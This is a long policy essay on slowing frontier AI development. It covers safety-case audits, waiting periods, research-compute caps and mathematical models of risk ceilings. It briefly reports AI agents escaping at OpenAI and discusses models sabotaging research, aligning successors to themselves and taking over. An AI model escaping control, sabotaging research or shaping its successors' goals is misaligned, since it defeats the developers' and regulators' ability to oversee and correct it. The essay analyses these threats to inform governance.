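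As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of every 100 models are dangerous, and that auditors approve 90% of the safe models and half of the dangerous ones. They approve 81 safe models and 5 dangerous ones, so an approved model has about a 6% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%. If pressure leads them to approve 90% of the dangerous models too, they approve 81 safe models and 9 dangerous ones, and the chance is 10% again, the same as before the audit. Approval is then a formality, even though auditors still reject one model in ten.

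OpenAI's two pauses are some evidence against the most pessimistic version of this view. The company stopped, at great cost by its own account, though no law required it. But in September, and partly in August, it was responding to agents that had already escaped. Both pauses also ended once engineers had made repairs, although the largest run stayed on hold after the first. There is no public example of OpenAI abandoning a run only because its leaders found a safety case unconvincing, the situation that worries Westover. Karnofsky's account of the pressure at Anthropic supports that worry.

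This objection is partly about science and partly about institutions. Clearer tests would make it more embarrassing to approve a bad safety case, but even a perfect test wouldn't remove the commercial pressure on the people who interpret it. Unlike OpenAI's internal vetoes, independent auditors with legal powers would reduce this problem.

#### It discourages testing

Westover also expects that companies would run fewer tests in which a model might do something bad, such as hacking tests, and would release fewer models to the public. People might then underestimate what the best models can do.

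When OpenAI suspended training in September, it also suspended evaluations of its most capable models, so it stopped collecting some of the evidence that a safety case needs. Suspending the evaluations was reasonable, since both the July and September incidents happened in research environments. Moving safety work into secure environments first, as OpenAI did in August, limits the loss of evidence. Under a rule requiring safety cases, refusing to run an important test could also count against the developer.

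### Using risk assessment before it is mature

Westover agrees that risk assessment should inform the pace of development. He wants it to cover everything a company does, including its security and research, not only the immediate harm its next deployment might cause. He also thinks incidents like the one at Hugging Face are already enough evidence that development at top speed isn't safe, so companies shouldn't wait for a mature science before slowing down. In the meantime, he prefers simpler limits on AI research, such as the delays and caps described in the next section.

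His colleagues at the AI Futures Project argued the other side well in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which called a well-implemented risk-based rule ideal. Such a rule would give companies a reason to choose safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and would let them advance when they had a strong safety case. A cap on computing power treats careful and reckless companies alike. But the essay also warned that a rule based on subjective judgements is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

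For now, a simple cap and a safety case could work together. The cap would set the top speed, and a failed safety case would stop a company sooner. A successful case wouldn't allow the company to exceed the cap until auditors had shown they could tell good cases from bad ones, for instance by finding serious flaws that other experts had planted in them.

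## Waiting periods and caps on research compute

A rule based on safety cases requires someone who can tell safe models from dangerous ones. A waiting period or a cap on research compute slows development without that judgement, because the regulator only has to count days or measure computing power.

### Amodei's waiting period

In the essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei described the use of AI to improve AI as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data or to make calculations on their chips more efficient. At the other end is full recursive self-improvement. He thought that this might soon be possible and that no company should do it.

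He proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies could use a significantly more capable frontier model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Meanwhile, the company could still use the model for safety research, and the wait by itself wouldn't stop the company from selling it.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making later models more capable. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* notes that Anthropic can use the model immediately for safety and security work, and that Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

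BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from competitors and investors. Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. The share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, so investors don't seem to have minded, but perhaps only because they expected the measures to cost little.

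Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay and the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks "substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

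### What evaluators could do in the meantime

A waiting period lets testers examine a finished model before it can influence its successors. This matters if a misaligned model might sabotage research or pass its goals on to the next model.

Fourteen days is short for outside testing of a new model. METR and Redwood Research took three weeks to probe OpenAI's monitoring, Transluce planned six weeks for its pilot, and Apollo Research planned four months. These projects suggest how long careful outside work takes, although none of them tested a single new model. Sixty days would be enough for the first two, but 90 wouldn't be enough for Apollo's.

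On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out how such a wait might operate:

1. During training, the company regularly saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. It sends an auditor a hash of each one it may want to use, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
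2. For a fixed number of days after that, it may use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together.
3. The company may keep training the model during the wait.
4. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model is already causing damage and a newly trained one could stop it.

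This is stricter than Amodei's proposal in one respect, since it blocks nearly all internal use, not just capability research. But annawang decided against blocking further training, partly because companies might then offer fewer checkpoints for testing.

The agency's power to extend the wait could tie it to oversight capacity. If a model has to wait Q days for a free team of evaluators, and the team then needs A days to assess it, the agency could set the wait at

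W = max(60, Q + A).

With a queue of five weeks and an assessment of six, the company would wait 77 days. If the queue grew to 12 weeks, it would wait 126 days. If the agency hired enough evaluators to eliminate the queue, the wait would return to 60 days. The agency wouldn't need to measure capability and oversight on the same scale.

Amodei didn't propose such a formula, though. If the agency took no action, the wait would end even if the evaluators hadn't finished, as it would under the deadline in OpenAI's framework for CAISI. A bad result wouldn't automatically extend the wait either. Amodei's outline handles bad results separately by letting the government block the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, but somebody would again have to judge the model.

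### How much delay a wait would cause

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect on two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and can fully automate their work. The second is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland reports the median delays.

| Waiting period | Delay to the first milestone | Delay to the second milestone |
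|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The upper row assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. The lower row assumes the 14-day wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The medians come from wide distributions, so the real delays could be much shorter or longer.

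By the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use everything the company has learned since November. The six weeks therefore do little to slow the field, but Anthropic may still use them well, because it wanted them for security and alignment.

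Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't an independent check. They concluded that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in September.

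Waiting periods add up because the company has to wait again with each generation of models. Häggström assumed six more generations of Claude before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, so waits of 14 days would total 84 days. Häggström considered this calculation generous to Amodei, because six generations may be far too many and because it assumes no progress during the waits. On the same assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, about what Amodei wanted.

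The difference between 360 days and Gould and Bostock's 126 comes largely from what researchers do while they wait. They can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If it lets them work at a fraction f of the speed that the new model would allow, each wait of W days costs W(1 − f) days, and n generations cost

nW(1 − f).

For six generations and f = 0.6, a 14-day wait causes a delay of 34 days and a 60-day wait causes a delay of 144 days. Both delays are fairly close to their results. The true value of f is unknown, but it would be lower if each new model were a large improvement on the last, and the same wait would then cause a longer delay.

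Delays don't add up in this way if a company finishes models faster than the waits end. A company that finishes one every three weeks and waits 60 days for each has several waits running at once. In effect, its researchers always work with a model about two months old. If AI did all the research, and its speed were proportional to the capability C of the model in use, then with a wait of L months

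dC/dt = r × C(t − L),

where r is the growth rate without a wait. The solution for a two-month wait depends heavily on how fast capability would otherwise grow.

| Time for capability to double without a wait | With a two-month wait |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 3 months | 4.2 months |
| 1 month | 2 months |

A wait therefore has the advantage of slowing development only a little when progress is slow and much more when AI is rapidly improving itself. As the AI Futures Project points out, even people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen might accept such a rule, because they'd expect it to have little effect. The slowdown would be smaller than in the table because human researchers don't have to wait.

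### The options from August

The AI Futures Project had listed a much longer wait among four options for the US government in August 2026:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for instance by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may assist AI research
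- a cap on the estimated risk of catastrophe per month, which the next section discusses

It recommended starting with a simple option and moving towards better ones that are harder to run, and adopting either the minimum shares or the nine-month rule, not both. It was confident that companies should slow down a lot once AI could fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030, and they disagreed about whether companies should slow down sharply before then.

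The nine-month rule would probably let the public use a model before its developer could use it for AI research, so society would have longer to react. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or align its successor to itself.

The company would have to publish the results of research done with the 25% for safety and, with some exceptions, the code, because regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from capability research. If it used this computing power to make its models more capable, it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's best models and methods for fear of revealing them, which would make the safety work less useful. The AI Futures Project therefore suggested starting at about 5% and raising the share once the details worked.

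### Counting and capping research compute

By November, the group had developed a related plan. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power and then move much of it away from capability research.

A company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, for how long and on what data. It would convert different kinds of chip into a common unit and have both AI and people classify each job. An outside auditor would check the results. In a fuller version published a day earlier, Dean and Larsen suggest that the company publicly report every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as something other than capability research. They would put the figures in a document for which a company can face penalties, ideally its financial reports.

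They illustrate the shift with these shares of a company's computing power.

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that barely affects capability, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

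Customer conversations that the company trains on also count as capability work, so the company's total for such work falls from 66% to 20%. Of the 46 percentage points this frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to filters and 7 to safety and similar research. The company would lose less money than the cut in research suggests, because it could serve more than twice as many customers if it could find them. Leicht notes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that Mark Zuckerberg had suggested such a shift at Meta, though a skeptic might attribute this to Meta always having been better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

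The proposal is somewhat stricter than the example. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of very rapid self-improvement, by about a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal.

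A cap might cause a longer delay than a 60-day wait because it slows all capability research from the first day, while a wait only withholds the newest model. A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

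If a company cuts its research compute from 66 units to 15 and labour stays the same, progress slows to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51%, of its earlier speed. The real slowdown would be larger, because the AI models that do part of the labour run on the same capped compute.

Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Allowing for this, AI itself would account for less than half of the company's acceleration, rather than METR's figure of 80%, and a cap on research compute would be a more promising way to slow progress. But the argument relies on an assumption about how Anthropic used its compute, which METR didn't get to check.

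Labs can expand safety research without slowing capability research by using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking computing power from customers with taking it from capability research. In a scenario where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces that chance to 51% without delaying any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research results in a risk within one percentage point of that.

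This challenges Larsen and Dean's example, where customers receive most of the compute that capability research gives up. However, Gan's regulator limits how much service customers may lose and how long any capability may be delayed, so the study doesn't test a very long slowdown. It also assumes that extra safety research reduces the risk, which is least certain when the work requires new ideas, not just more experiments.

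### What counts, and how to cheat

Both designs require the agency to decide which category something falls into rather than whether it is safe. For a waiting period, the agency has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. If the threshold were 5 points on an index, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that each gain 3 points over the one before. annawang would instead compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so the second model in the series would be 6 points ahead and have to wait. A company that wrongly said a model didn't have to wait would face a penalty.

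The hash also prevents a company from starting the waiting period with an early version of a model and swapping in a much better one on the last day, because each version the company wants to use has its own waiting period.

The hard part of designing a cap is deciding what counts as capability research. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capability at all, even if it also improves safety. This discourages companies from relabelling capability research as safety research, but it penalises useful safety work that also makes models more capable. They admit they can't give a precise definition, but think this is tolerable as long as work outside the cap can't improve capability much.

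Dean and Larsen don't think their basic auditing method would work against a company determined to cheat. With stronger measures, they believe auditors could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a company that reported using 15% for research, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, or two-fifths more. They worry most about research run on computing power missing from the company's records and about misclassified work, both of which can happen by accident.

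Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that enforcing a waiting period would require nearly the same records as enforcing a cap on research compute. Auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal jobs used the new model for research, and that the company had no hidden chips. They would also have to stop the company from getting the research done elsewhere. For instance, a contractor could use the publicly released model to design experiments and sell the results back, or the company could use a competitor's latest model while its own was waiting. Anthropic's 14-day pledge covers only what Anthropic does with its own models. A law could close these gaps by applying to every frontier developer and to research they buy from others.

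Legal growth can also weaken a cap. For example, a company might have 100 units of compute and use 66 of them for capability research. A 15% cap would cut that to 15 units, but once the company had bought enough chips to have 440 units, 15% would be 66 again. The company would get back to its earlier pace of research in just over two years if its total compute doubled every year, or in about 13 months if it also learned to get twice as much out of each unit every year. It would still be doing far less research than it could without the cap, but it would be progressing faster than the regulator probably intended. A cap on the absolute amount of compute would deal with the new chips but not with the better methods.

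Leicht accepts that limits on inputs such as computing power are easy to measure and agree on, but thinks they are fairly easy to game. He would combine them with safety standards and a limit on how much progress companies may make at a time. He also expects politicians to act once the speed of AI alarms them and, if nobody has prepared a better method, to choose something cruder, such as shutting down a lab or two. An imperfect cap is easier to justify when compared with such a measure than with a well-run system of safety cases, which doesn't exist yet.

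elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider a cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better, and a combination best if politics allows it. The cap would slow research immediately, and the wait would have more effect over the long term. Since both depend on similar records, a regulator that had set up one could add the other fairly cheaply.

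### When the limit ignores oversight

A fixed limit makes it more likely that oversight will keep up with capability, but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a cap reduces capability growth from 10 points a quarter to 5. If oversight improves by 8 points a quarter, the cap holds back models that oversight could have handled. If oversight improves by only 2, the gap between capability and oversight widens by 12 points in a year, even though the company obeys the cap.

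A constant share for research may also provide the extra time too early. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that it gains most of its time at relatively low levels of capability. Time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. A rule about the age of models is better in this respect because it allows faster progress at first and slows it more towards the end. However, early delay has one clear benefit if security is poor, because it postpones the date by which more capable models could be stolen.

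A fixed limit also doesn't adjust to specific failures. If a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, the company should stop using the model until it understands what went wrong. Under a cap, it could keep using the model within its compute budget, and under a 60-day waiting period, it could resume using the model when the period ended, even if it still didn't know what went wrong.

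Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing from conditional pacing and puts case-by-case adjustments somewhere in between. Amodei's wait falls in between because the agency can extend it. So does the AI Futures Project's August plan for minimum shares, which the government would adjust after measuring how fast capability was growing. But capability measurements alone can't show whether oversight is keeping up. The regulator would also need results such as the share of planted bad actions that a company's monitors catch. If that share fell when a new model arrived, the regulator could lengthen the wait or lower the cap until the share recovered.

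## Mathematical models of a limit under uncertainty about safety research

A regulator could cap the estimated chance of catastrophe per month instead of limiting time or computing power. This risk ceiling was the most ambitious of the AI Futures Project's options. It could delay a company so long that a rival overtakes it, so the regulator might also want a deadline. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out when a regulator can promise both. The answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

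### Hazard rates

A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time. If the rate is 0.01 a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 11%.

A hazard rate can also be greater than 1. A rate of 2.82 a month, kept up for a whole month, gives a probability of 94%.

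The AI Futures Project suggested a ceiling of 1% a month on the risk from each company. If three companies all run at that rate, the total risk reaches 40% in 17 months. US aviation rules, which the group cited for comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. Even so, the group thought companies might find the 1% ceiling extremely difficult to meet once AI was rapidly improving itself.

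### Why going slower isn't enough

A model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions, so the danger grows with every month it runs. Gan calls this danger state hazard. Training a stronger model adds dangers that nobody has examined yet, which Gan calls step hazard. Gan assumes that step hazard depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes.

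In an invented example, a company plans ten steps that each add 0.02 to cumulative hazard, and running its models adds another 0.005 a month.

| Schedule | Hazard from the steps | Hazard from running models | Total | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 30 months, no progress in safety | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 30% |
| 30 months, safety research halves both hazards | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 16% |

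Going slower doesn't reduce the hazard from the steps, because the company still takes all ten. The company also spends another year running dangerous models. The delay helps only if researchers use it to make the models safer.

### Capability, safety knowledge and hazard

Gan models a period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Three equations describe how capability F, safety knowledge S and the hazard rate λ change over that period:

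dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

dS/dt = a × σ × y(s)

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|
| t | Time in months | 0 to 18 at full speed |
| F | Capability of the best model | Rises from 0 to 1 |
| K | The company's computing power | Doubles every 6 months |
| x, s | Shares of K for capability research and safety research | 50% and 5% at full speed; customers get the other 45% |
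| φ(F) | How productive capability research is with a model of capability F | Ten times higher at the end than at the start |
| ε | How strongly research speed responds to computing power | 0.5, so four times the computing power doubles the speed |
| S | Safety knowledge | Starts at 0; each additional 0.69 (ln 2) halves the hazard |
| σ | Knowledge gained per month when safety gets its usual 5% | 0.086 |
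| y(s) | How much faster or slower knowledge grows at other shares | 1 at 5%; 2.74 at 100% |
| a | True productivity of safety research, relative to the value of σ above | Unknown |
| h(F) | State hazard per month before any safety research | 2.82 for the final model |
| k(F) | Step hazard per unit of capability before any safety research | Rises with F |

Better AI models speed up capability research through φ, which represents recursive self-improvement. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both kinds of hazard by the same factor, e^(−S). Putting more computing power into safety has diminishing returns. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, twenty times the usual share, safety knowledge grows only 2.74 times as fast.

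Most of the scenario's numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It supposed that the period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover, and that a good risk-based regime could cut that risk to about 40%. Gan converts the 40% guess into a figure for the productivity of safety research by treating the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues as usual and computing power does not grow.

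A probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and 40% corresponds to 0.511. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a year of research leaves about 36% of that hazard, which reduces the total from 1.386 to 0.493. Running the existing model during the pause adds 0.018, bringing the total to 0.511. Gan therefore sets σ at 0.086, which corresponds to 8.3% a month, and calls it the fitted productivity. At this value, a equals 1.

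### The minimum productivity

Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline says that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months stand for the time a rival would need to catch up, which the next section discusses. The whole period can therefore last at most 18 + 12 = 30 months. The central calculation is short:

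1. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Researchers therefore have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since log₂ 57 ≈ 5.8.
3. With all computing power devoted to safety, knowledge grows by 0.086 × 2.74 = 0.236 a month, so one halving takes 0.693 / 0.236 = 2.9 months.
4. All the halvings together take 17.2 months (before rounding), which fits within 30.
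5. If safety research is less productive than the fitted value, they take 17.2 / a months. This exceeds 30 when a is below 17.2 / 30 = 0.57.

If the regulator can't rule out that safety research is only half as productive as Gan's fitted value implies, it can't promise both the ceiling and the deadline, because the work might take more than 34 months. The calculation already gives safety research all the computing power for the entire period, so rearranging the schedule wouldn't help.

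The regulator could promise a looser ceiling instead. At half the fitted productivity, 30 months of the fastest possible learning would lower the final hazard to about 0.082 a month, or 2.7% per company. The regulator couldn't guarantee a lower hazard without a longer deadline.

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary but may not be sufficient, since a company that spends everything on safety can't develop its models.

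### Learn, then replay

Gan shows that a simple policy comes fairly close to this minimum. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then develops its models just as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

By then the company's computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half of the old total needs only an eighth of the new one. The company can put the other seven-eighths into safety research, so safety knowledge keeps growing almost as fast as before.

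| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Probability of catastrophe | Value of services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% at fitted productivity | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 8% at 0.69 of fitted productivity; 2% at fitted productivity | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1 | 8% at fitted productivity | 4.1% |
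| Learn for 12 months, then return to the usual 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% at fitted productivity, where it breaks the ceiling | 4.7% |

Most of the difference between 0.57 and 0.69 comes from step hazard, which the minimum calculation leaves out. When the company takes its last steps at full pace, step hazard doubles the total, so researchers need one more halving. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy could keep both promises.

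Gan's main comparison is between a risk of 8% and a risk of 75%, but the 8% assumes less productive safety research than the 75% does. With the same fitted productivity in both cases, the risk falls from 75% to 2%.

The 13% loss over five years is harder to accept than it looks, because customers would get nothing for the first 30 months. The loss looks small because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the value arrives later. Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, even though a company with no customers would struggle to pay for that growth. Without it, development after the learning year would still need half of the company's computing power. If the period took 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the five-year loss would be 43%.

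Gan doesn't say how much risk reduction would justify such a loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On that view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. A regulator that also cared about future generations would want a much lower ceiling.

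### When to learn

The policy assumes that what researchers learn from early models will still protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose, learning for a year and then replaying would require a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. If Amodei is right that the models of 2023 were too primitive to learn much from, today's models may be a poor guide to much more capable ones.

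Gan compares start dates for a 12-month pause in which computing power is moved from capability research to safety research. If safety research stays equally productive and no knowledge becomes useless, starting immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half the early knowledge becomes useless, waiting until the tenth month is best. But the gain from waiting is small, since the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%.

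Waiting too long can be a much worse mistake. Three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. In the version where knowledge keeps its value, a pause of this kind stops being worthwhile after about month 17, because the company would be running a very dangerous model during the pause, with little future danger left to prevent.

These comparisons assume that a step is equally dangerous at any speed, which is questionable because faster steps leave evaluators less time for each model. Gan's assumption also has the odd consequence that, in the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. The company accumulates computing power during the pause, so it then spends less time at each of the dangerous later levels. Gan acknowledges that moving through them faster could instead add to the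 danger.

### A ceiling can raise the total risk

A company could also comply with a ceiling by developing at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, in month 13, and only then slowing down and moving the freed computing power into safety research. Gan compares this with fixed shares, a version of the AI Futures Project's minimum shares that keeps capability research at 7.7% of computing power and safety research at 25% from the start.

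| Productivity of safety research | Delay with the ceiling | Risk with the ceiling | Delay with fixed shares | Risk with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 64.5% | 12 months | 16.4% |
| Half of it | 25 months | 81.6% | 12 months | 40.3% |
| A quarter of it | 52 months | 95.1% | 12 months | 59.7% |

In each row, Gan adjusts the dangers so that the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If safety research is weak, the company can spend years just below the limit on monthly risk while the total risk accumulates. At 4.92% a month, the chance of catastrophe over five years is 95%, which is higher than at full speed.

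If Gan instead leaves the dangers unchanged when productivity is halved, the risk at full speed rises to 93.5%. The ceiling reduces it only to about 88% and still misses the deadline by a wide margin.

A ceiling fixes the monthly risk and lets the delay vary, while fixed shares do the reverse. Fixed shares do better in the table largely because the company begins serious safety work at the start. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the risk from 75% to about 80%, because the company spends longer running dangerous models.

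A regulator could avoid part of this problem by also limiting cumulative hazard. A limit of 0.1 for the whole period, for example, would keep the probability of catastrophe below 10%. The company would still have to produce enough safety knowledge before the deadline.

### The adaptive speed limit

The regulator in Gan's model doesn't know how well safety research works. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that doesn't know whether a technology is beneficial or harmful, or how much the firm building it has learned.

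In each period, the firm decides how far to scale the technology up, by developing or deploying it further. It can learn about the technology's effects by scaling it up and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. But it can't undo earlier scaling. The firm agrees with society about which outcomes are good and bad, but it may gain more than society does from the good ones or suffer less from the bad ones.

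The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge and had only its own information, and caps the firm at that level. The firm pays nothing to scale up to the cap. New evidence changes how quickly the regulator raises the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, fixed cap or other rule in their model has a better worst-case outcome for society than this adaptive speed limit. A rule's worst case is the combination of the firm's private knowledge and preferences that would leave society worst off under that rule.

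The proof has two parts. First, no rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by running the technology itself. This is because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case the regulator could have made the same choices. Second, the adaptive limit guarantees at least this much. If the firm reaches the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have a reason to expect harm or to wait for more information. Relative to its gains, society has at least as much to lose from harm as the firm does, so the firm's caution is good for society too. Most of the formal proof extends this argument to many periods, where stopping short also keeps options open.

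Suppose society would gain 10 from a proposed step if the technology is safe and lose 30 if it is dangerous. The firm would gain 10 if it is safe and lose only 5 if it is dangerous. The regulator estimates a 20% chance of danger, so it expects society to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 and allows the step.

| What the firm privately learns | What the firm does | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|
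| Nothing new | Goes ahead | 2 |
| A 25% chance that it finds an 80% risk of danger; otherwise no danger | Stops if it finds the danger | 7.5 |
| A 50% chance that it finds a 40% risk of danger; otherwise no danger | Goes ahead either way | 2 |

In the last row, the firm sometimes goes ahead when society should expect to lose 6, because the firm expects to gain 4. The guarantee holds, since society's average result is no worse than 2. But a regulator that knew what the firm knew would have blocked the step in those cases and raised the average to 5. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who can tell the regulator what the firm knows.

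Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive limit is the only rule that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. A subsidy for firms that reach the cap could offer the same guarantee, but the regulator would later want to abolish it because it tempts firms to ignore their own doubts. The adaptive limit's durability would be valuable, given that Anthropic's promise to pause didn't last once keeping it looked bad for the company. However, the proof concerns a regulator that wants what is best for society, not a company that promises to restrain itself.

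Some of the assumptions fit AI better than others. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the firm knows everything the regulator knows, but outsiders sometimes notice trouble first, as Hugging Face did in July. A regulator could handle such cases by telling the firm what it knows.

The assumption that nobody can undo scaling up fits leaked research and stolen models, but a company can withdraw a model it still controls. Unlike the cap in the theorem, which never falls, a limit tied to oversight sometimes has to be lowered.

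The model also assumes a single firm and a regulator that can see exactly how far the technology has advanced and enforce the cap perfectly. The regulator has to know the possible benefits and harms well enough to choose the cap. The theorem therefore supports a firm cap that responds to evidence, but it doesn't establish what the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that question open, along with who should decide and how to enforce the limits. In June 2026 they thought AI might still be some distance from needing any such policy.

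They also consider a version in which a harmful technology can become safe over time, for example through safety research. The adaptive limit still gives the best guarantee. But to set the cap, the regulator now has to know how quickly the technology is likely to become safe, which is similar to the productivity that Gan treats as unknown.

### Where the numbers would come from

The AI Futures Project gave its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the resulting scenario illustrative and notes that treating the 40% as the result of a particular kind of pause is a modelling assumption.

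The result depends heavily on this guess. If the AI Futures Project had said 55% instead of 40%, the same method would give a fitted productivity of 4.7% of later hazard removed per month instead of 8.3%. With the same ceiling and the rest of the scenario refitted, the minimum time to comply would rise from 17.2 months to about 25.5, leaving only about 4.5 of the 30 months for setbacks.

The 75% figure has less effect on the required productivity, as long as the ceiling changes with it. Gan cites forecasters who put the risk of AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5 to 10%. With a lower risk at full speed and a ceiling lowered to match, Gan still gets 0.57 and 0.69. But someone who thinks the risk at full speed is only 5% may see no need for such a strict ceiling.

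A risk ceiling also requires people who can estimate the hazard. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government appoint several outside assessors with employee-level access to each company. They would estimate the risk for a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. None of this exists yet, and the group points out that METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, one of the most thorough outside assessments so far, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

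Experience won't quickly show whether the assessors are right. A year without catastrophe has an 89% chance of happening if the true hazard is 1% a month and a 55% chance if it is 5%, so it is weak evidence that a company is under the ceiling. Whether the company has to slow down also depends on how the government combines the assessors' estimates. If three assessors put the risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the average is 3.7% but the median is 1%.

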